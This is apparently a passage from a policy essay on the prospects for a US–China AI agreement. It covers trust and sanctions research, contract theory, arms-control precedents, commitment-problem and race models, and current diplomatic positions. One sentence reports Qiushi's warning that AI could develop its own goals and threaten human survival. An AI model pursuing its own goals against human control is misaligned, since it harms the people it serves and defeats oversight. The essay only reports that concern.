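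In two experiments, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that cooperation fell after they removed a system of rewards and punishments, and that a loss of trust helped explain this. A moral appeal was as effective as the sanctions at first, and the cooperation it produced was more likely to last. Groups that have sanctions can also find it hard to give them up. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* that groups that already had a sanctioning system strongly supported keeping it, whatever they learned about how others behaved. These groups were also more pessimistic about what they could achieve.

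These results concern people who started with some trust. In 1986, Yamagishi studied people who started with little. Members of small groups could contribute money to the group, which benefited the others, and could also pay into a fund used to fine whoever contributed least. Members with little general trust in others contributed less to the group when there was no effective punishment, but they paid more into the fund, and they contributed much more to the group once the fines were heavy.

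Together, the experiments suggest that enforcement helps most where there is little trust and does the most harm where there is a lot. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, add that the effect of enforcement depends on how much people trust the authority that imposes it.

### Contracts and good relations between firms

Long relationships between firms provide evidence unavailable from short experiments with strangers. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger asked whether formal contracts replace good relations between firms or support them. They surveyed senior corporate managers in depth, according to *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, a news item from Washington University in St Louis. Managers with more detailed contracts also tended to report closer and more cooperative relations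 with the other firm, and exchanges with both detailed contracts and cooperative relations went better. Poppo and Zenger concluded that contracts and good relations complement each other. A contract can protect the early stages of a relationship, while good relations help the parties deal with what they did not foresee when they wrote the contract.

In *Trust within and between organizations*, Deakin and Wilkinson compared business relations across countries and similarly found no evidence that heavy regulation and formal contracts necessarily reduce trust. They also found some signs that conflict is more likely where shared rules are minimal.

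This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal controls usually damage a relationship. It doesn't prove that contracts produce good relations, because managers who like each other may write their contracts more carefully, and countries with strong institutions may differ in many other ways.

*Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. The study examined 102 disputes between firms and distinguished control terms, which prohibit certain actions, from coordination terms, which set out how the parties will work together. Control terms increased each firm's trust in the other's competence but reduced its trust in the other's goodwill, and overall made the firms less likely to continue working together. Coordination terms increased trust in competence and made continued collaboration more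 likely. However, firms that already distrusted each other may have insisted on more control terms, which would produce part of the same pattern.

In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth suggested a reason for this difference. Formal rules can reassure people that a partner will do a particular task reliably, but they do not address doubts about whether the partner shares their values.

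In an AI agreement, a limit on training runs would be a control term. Coordination terms would include a definition of a reportable incident, the name of an official who answers the line at night, and a schedule for investigating alarms. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks most of these details, although they would reveal few secrets and, if Malhotra and Lumineau are right, would not damage goodwill.

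### From people and firms to states

Experimenters cannot randomly assign inspections to pairs of governments, so the evidence about states is indirect. Kessler and Leider's experiment is probably the closest match to a treaty, because it varies whether the parties agree to control and whether it binds both of them. INF and New START bound both sides, and both had agreed to the inspections. Under those conditions in the experiment, control did little or no harm. The inspections that the UN imposed on Iraq after 1991 bound only Iraq, as in the version of the experiment where control reduced giving. But Saddam Hussein probably obstructed them because he feared for his life, not because he resented being controlled.

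Rival governments also have less goodwill to lose than students who have just promised to share their money equally. The United States and China are more like Yamagishi's distrustful players, so the psychological damage from inspections is likely to be a much smaller problem than the exposure of secrets. That damage may matter more among AI companies, which already share some information voluntarily and whose safety researchers often know and like each other.

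The checks also differ in size. A minimum of 4 units out of 120 is a restriction of about 3 per cent, whereas a limit on the largest training runs would affect an AI company's most valuable work. Strong restrictions did less damage in the laboratory. If that holds for states, a token inspection regime could be worse than a serious one or none at all, because it would signal distrust without preventing much cheating. Governments negotiating under time pressure are quite likely to settle for a token regime.

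The evidence from firms needs different adjustments. A firm can sue a partner that breaks a contract or find another partner, but the United States can do neither with China. Governments, however, are used to formal controls. They routinely audit their own agencies and contractors, and in Kessler and Leider's study, the people who often used control were the ones who did not mind it.

The results about removing checks may apply best to treaties, because treaties expire and governments suspend them. By the time Russia suspended New START, it and the United States had little trust to fall back on. The war in Ukraine is enough to explain this, so we cannot tell whether decades of crediting the inspectors for each other's compliance also contributed. An AI agreement could reduce the risk by specifying when inspections will become less frequent, for example after five years without an unexplained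 alarm. A reduction both sides had planned would be less likely to look like the refused contract in Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment.

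## What checking cannot settle

A planned reduction in inspections works only if both governments still want the agreement when the date arrives. Better sensors cannot make them want it, make anyone respond to a breach, or keep the rules up to date as AI changes. The argument that checking is enough assumes that all of these things will happen anyway.

### If a lead in AI might last

According to the London think tank Chatham House, the main prize in the competition between the United States and China is artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which might give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that expected this would have little reason to believe promises about what would follow.

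Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can believe the other's promise to keep one. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both parties would gain from binding promises but have no way to make them.

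*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several such failures to large and rapid shifts in power. Suppose A will soon have an AI model that raises its chance of winning a conflict with B from 40 to 80 per cent, and that any conflict would destroy a fifth of what the two are competing for. If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent of the total. If B waits, A can expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, from fighting later. A will not settle for less, so B will get at most 36 per cent. Both would do better with a permanent equal split than by fighting now. But B cannot rely on A's promise to keep to an equal split, because A would want more once it had the model.

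If both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight when

*s*(1 − *c*) > *c*,

where *s* is the rise in A's chance of winning and *c* is the share that a conflict would destroy. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If a conflict would destroy half of everything, no shift in power could be large enough to make B fight. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state acquires it.

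Even if B inspected A's laboratories every day and understood A's motives perfectly, this problem would remain. Trust in A's goals would help only if A cared enough about B to give up an advantage it could easily take, and few governments expect that of a rival. But inspections might prevent the shift in power. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts of this size usually result from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear weapon. If B can see such a project early and credibly threaten to stop it, A may not begin.

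A race that endangers everyone also gives the leader something to lose. Count victory as worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing. Let *a* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, *b* be B's estimate of its own chance, and *r* be the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. Racing is then worth *a*(1 − *r*) to A and *b*(1 − *r*) to B, so some division of the benefits would suit both if

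(*a* + *b*)(1 − *r*) ≤ 1.

If the two sides agree about their chances, *a* and *b* add up to 1 and even a small risk is enough to make a deal possible. But if A puts its chance at 80 per cent and B puts its own at 50 per cent, a deal requires a risk of just over 23 per cent. Uncertainty about who will win therefore makes a deal more likely only if it makes the two sides less confident.

Fearon gives an example of overconfidence from 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Russians refused to compromise, and the Japanese could not correct them without revealing the plans that gave Japan its chance. An AI company with an impressive unreleased model has a similar problem, since demonstrating the model might convince rivals but also help them catch up.

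The two governments may not expect the same things from AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If Beijing shares that view, it has less reason to fear a permanent American lead, but also less reason to fear the catastrophe that would make a joint slowdown attractive. This may be changing. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

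### Who would respond to a breach

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government considering a violation cares less about being discovered than about what would happen next. For AI, what happens next depends heavily on timing. If inspectors need two months to find and confirm a secret training project, governments need another month to agree on a response, and a chip embargo takes six months to have much effect, the whole process takes nine months. In Gan's example, a country that broke out two years into a pause needed only 5.7 months to catch up with the leader.

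Once the model exists, the breach is also hard to undo, because no inspector can confirm that a government has deleted every copy. A government that broke the agreement could apologise and switch off the data centre but still keep the model. The destruction of a Soviet missile was easier to verify because American inspectors could watch workers cut it up.

By then B may also be too weak to carry out its threat. Fearon points out that a declining state would not need to fight early if it could commit to resisting later, when its rival is stronger. But it may prefer to give in when the time comes. B's nuclear weapons would still protect it from some demands, unless the new model helped A disable them, but a threat of nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. B's threats are most credible while the project is unfinished, when the evidence is also weakest.

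In a treaty with many members, each government would rather let others bear the burden of sanctions. AI companies have even fewer ways to punish a violation. A company that catches a competitor cheating can resume its own training or claim a deposit, but it cannot impose an embargo.

The parties could make a response more credible by agreeing on it in advance. For example, chips could need a new licence every month to keep working, and an inspectorate would withhold it after a confirmed breach, so the response wouldn't depend on anyone finding the courage to act. This would work only for chips with such a lock, and a government planning a breakout would try to use others.

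### Cases that nobody foresaw

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Oliver Hart developed the theory with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. Parties leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because bargaining over unlikely cases is expensive, and because they may both know a fact that neither can prove to a court. For instance, two AI companies might both realise that a new algorithm had made their limit on compute meaningless, but be unable to show this to an arbitrator without revealing the algorithm.

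The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, shows how much trouble a gap can cause. The negotiators knew that lasers or other new technology might replace interceptor missiles, and agreed to discuss limits if this happened. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems. Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading, but several of the treaty's American negotiators rejected it. The Clinton administration abandoned the Reagan reading in 1993. Satellites could not have settled the argument, because it was about what the treaty meant rather than what anyone had done.

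Hart and his colleagues concluded that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in cases the contract leaves out. Each government controls its own data centres, so each can interpret a gap in an agreement in its own favour. For example, a rule against large training runs might not mention a method that combines many small models, so a government could use that method and truthfully say it had kept every promise.

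Broad rules leave fewer gaps. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes, so it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But someone then has to judge purposes, which are harder to check than quantities. Members can also update the Convention's lists of chemicals. They added Novichok agents in November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning. That is quick for a treaty but would be slow for AI. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) warns that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology.

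A joint commission could revise the rules more often. But if it needed unanimity, a government that benefited from a gap in the rules could block any change. If it decided by majority with neutral members, both sides would have to trust those members. Either way, each party needs some confidence that the other wants the agreement to achieve its purpose and will not exploit every gap.

### Three meanings of "shared goals"

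People who say that rivals need shared goals may mean that rivals must agree on ultimate values, agree on rules, or share an interest in avoiding a particular outcome.

Enemies can have a common interest. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on this idea, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid an unintended war and to limit the damage if one began. They counted both treaties and informal restraint as arms control. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Whatever it thought of Soviet aims, the United States had an interest in preventing a rogue officer from firing a Soviet missile.

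People with a common interest still have to agree on rules, just as two drivers who both want to avoid a collision have to agree on which side of the road to use. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how people can reach such agreements without sharing deeper beliefs, and called the results "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may vote for the same law protecting an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because they want stable ecosystems or because the species might yield a medicine. Similarly, an American official might support a limit on training to give safety researchers more time, and a Chinese official might support it because uncontrolled AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

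Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a principle, such as Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but disagree about what it requires.

An agreement between parties with different reasons for accepting it is vulnerable when something unforeseen happens, because they may not agree on how to change it. Suppose a new algorithm halved the compute needed for a dangerous model. A party that had accepted a limit on compute to gain time for safety research would want to halve the limit. A party that had accepted it to stop a rival from pulling ahead might first ask which country would lose more.

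The table shows what three possible arrangements would need.

| Arrangement | Common interest | Agreement on rules | Agreement on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Both prefer restraint to a race | The limit, how to count compute, the response to a breach and how to revise the limit | None while the rules fit the technology |
| Incident warning | Both want to avoid harm from accidents and false alarms | What counts as an incident, whom to call and how soon | None, but each must trust the other to report incidents that leave no outside trace |
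| Jointly owned AI project | Both prefer a shared model to the risk of losing a race | Costs, security, access and voting | Some, because the partners cannot list every future use of the model |

The joint project could in principle solve the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer some of its sources of power, since this makes its promises easier to believe. If two governments could use their most advanced model only together, neither would gain a decisive lead from it. But the computers would probably be on one government's territory, and that government might seize them.

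Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor as examples of rivals pooling resources. ITER's members agree on what a fusion reactor is for, and the project is still nine years behind schedule. Partners who jointly owned a powerful AI model would have to decide whether it could design weapons, advise police or criticise a government. If each had a veto, any of them could hold up the whole project to win an unrelated dispute. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a joint computing cluster used only for safety research, which would need much less agreement about values.

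### Two developers who both want safe AI

Even complete agreement on values would not always prevent a race. Imagine that A and B care only about avoiding a catastrophe. A thinks that a model it builds carefully has a 5 per cent risk of causing one, but that B's would have a 20 per cent risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a developer's own model. If only one developer races, it finishes first. Otherwise they have equal chances, and only the first model matters. A then estimates the risk of a catastrophe as follows:

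| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 12.5% | 25% |
| A races | 10% | 17.5% |

A believes that its own racing makes the world safer whatever B does. If B has the same opinion of A as A has of B, both race and estimate the risk at 17.5 per cent, although each thinks it would be 12.5 per cent if both slowed down. They face a prisoner's dilemma even though their goals are identical. If both are wrong about each other and each could build a model with a 5 per cent risk, racing has raised the real risk from 5 to 10 per cent.

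A would race against a slow rival whenever it thinks the rival's extra risk is more than twice the risk added by haste. Haste adds 5 points here, so A would race if the difference exceeded 10, and it puts the difference at 15. If evaluators convinced A that B's risk was 12 per cent instead of 20, the difference would fall to 7 points. The developers would then be in a stag hunt, provided B also revised its opinion of A. Checking can thus help where shared goals fail, although evaluators cannot yet measure such risks anywhere near this precisely.

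The example resembles the present dispute in some ways. Each side's caution looks to the other like an attempt to win. In his essay calling for slower development, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says the Communist Party probably believes that it has Chinese laboratories under control, and that the greater danger is an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

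Better evidence about accidents would not settle the whole dispute, because Amodei also objects to authoritarian governments leading in AI. But even two companies with similar values could disagree about which was more careful, and OpenAI's promise to assist a "value-aligned" competitor leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research carried an acceptable risk for rivals to share. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judged that research on verification and common protocols suited cooperation better than shared infrastructure and evaluations did.

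| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A partner shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or help a partner improve its models |

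Evaluation methods can improve models because testers try to find out the most a model can do. Asking a language model to "think step by step", for example, helps testers but also makes the model better at many tasks. The ranking is based on Bucknall and colleagues' judgement, not measurements, and it compares the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. Still, it suggests that starting with Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be riskier than starting with a definition of incidents, even though Harack and colleagues rated the sharing of knowledge as easy to verify.

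Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls such exchanges "delicate but doable". He would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. But there is no agreed scale for measuring either percentage. Sheehan regards trust between the two countries as "unrealistic and unnecessary", and hopes instead that talks will give each side confidence in the other's understanding of the risks. This confidence concerns competence rather than intentions, and officials can partly test it by asking detailed questions.

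### Is a US-China deal likely?

Chatham House thinks enforceable limits are politically untenable for now, because the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. It thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis. It also argues that governments increasingly disagree about both values and facts. Disagreement about facts seems the greater obstacle, because rivals can agree on a limit for different reasons but are unlikely to accept one if they disagree about whether the danger exists.

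Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, is sceptical for a simpler reason. He thinks the leaders have not tried very hard, complains that they chose ceremony over action at the September summit, and suggests that the hotline might be little more than Bessent and a Chinese vice premier answering their phones.

Each country also doubts that the other would join a slowdown in good faith. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* often hearing that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Bessent said much the same on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese experts told Qi (2026) for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate really want to contain China.

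The Center for American Progress is more hopeful, and argues that talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It cites a commentary in which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said the talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. This would separate a common interest from the rest of the rivalry, much as Schelling and Halperin recommended. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Many doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that the plan would work. Some influential policy specialists privately expressed interest. Inspections could address some of the doubts about whether a slowdown would work, but a proposal that also tightened restrictions on Chinese chips would probably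 confirm the suspicions about motives.

The sceptics and the optimists are mostly discussing different kinds of agreement. Sheehan agrees with Chatham House that binding agreements are probably impossible at present, but he thinks each country can make its own AI safer and tell the other how. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but it is unclear whether these would forbid anything.
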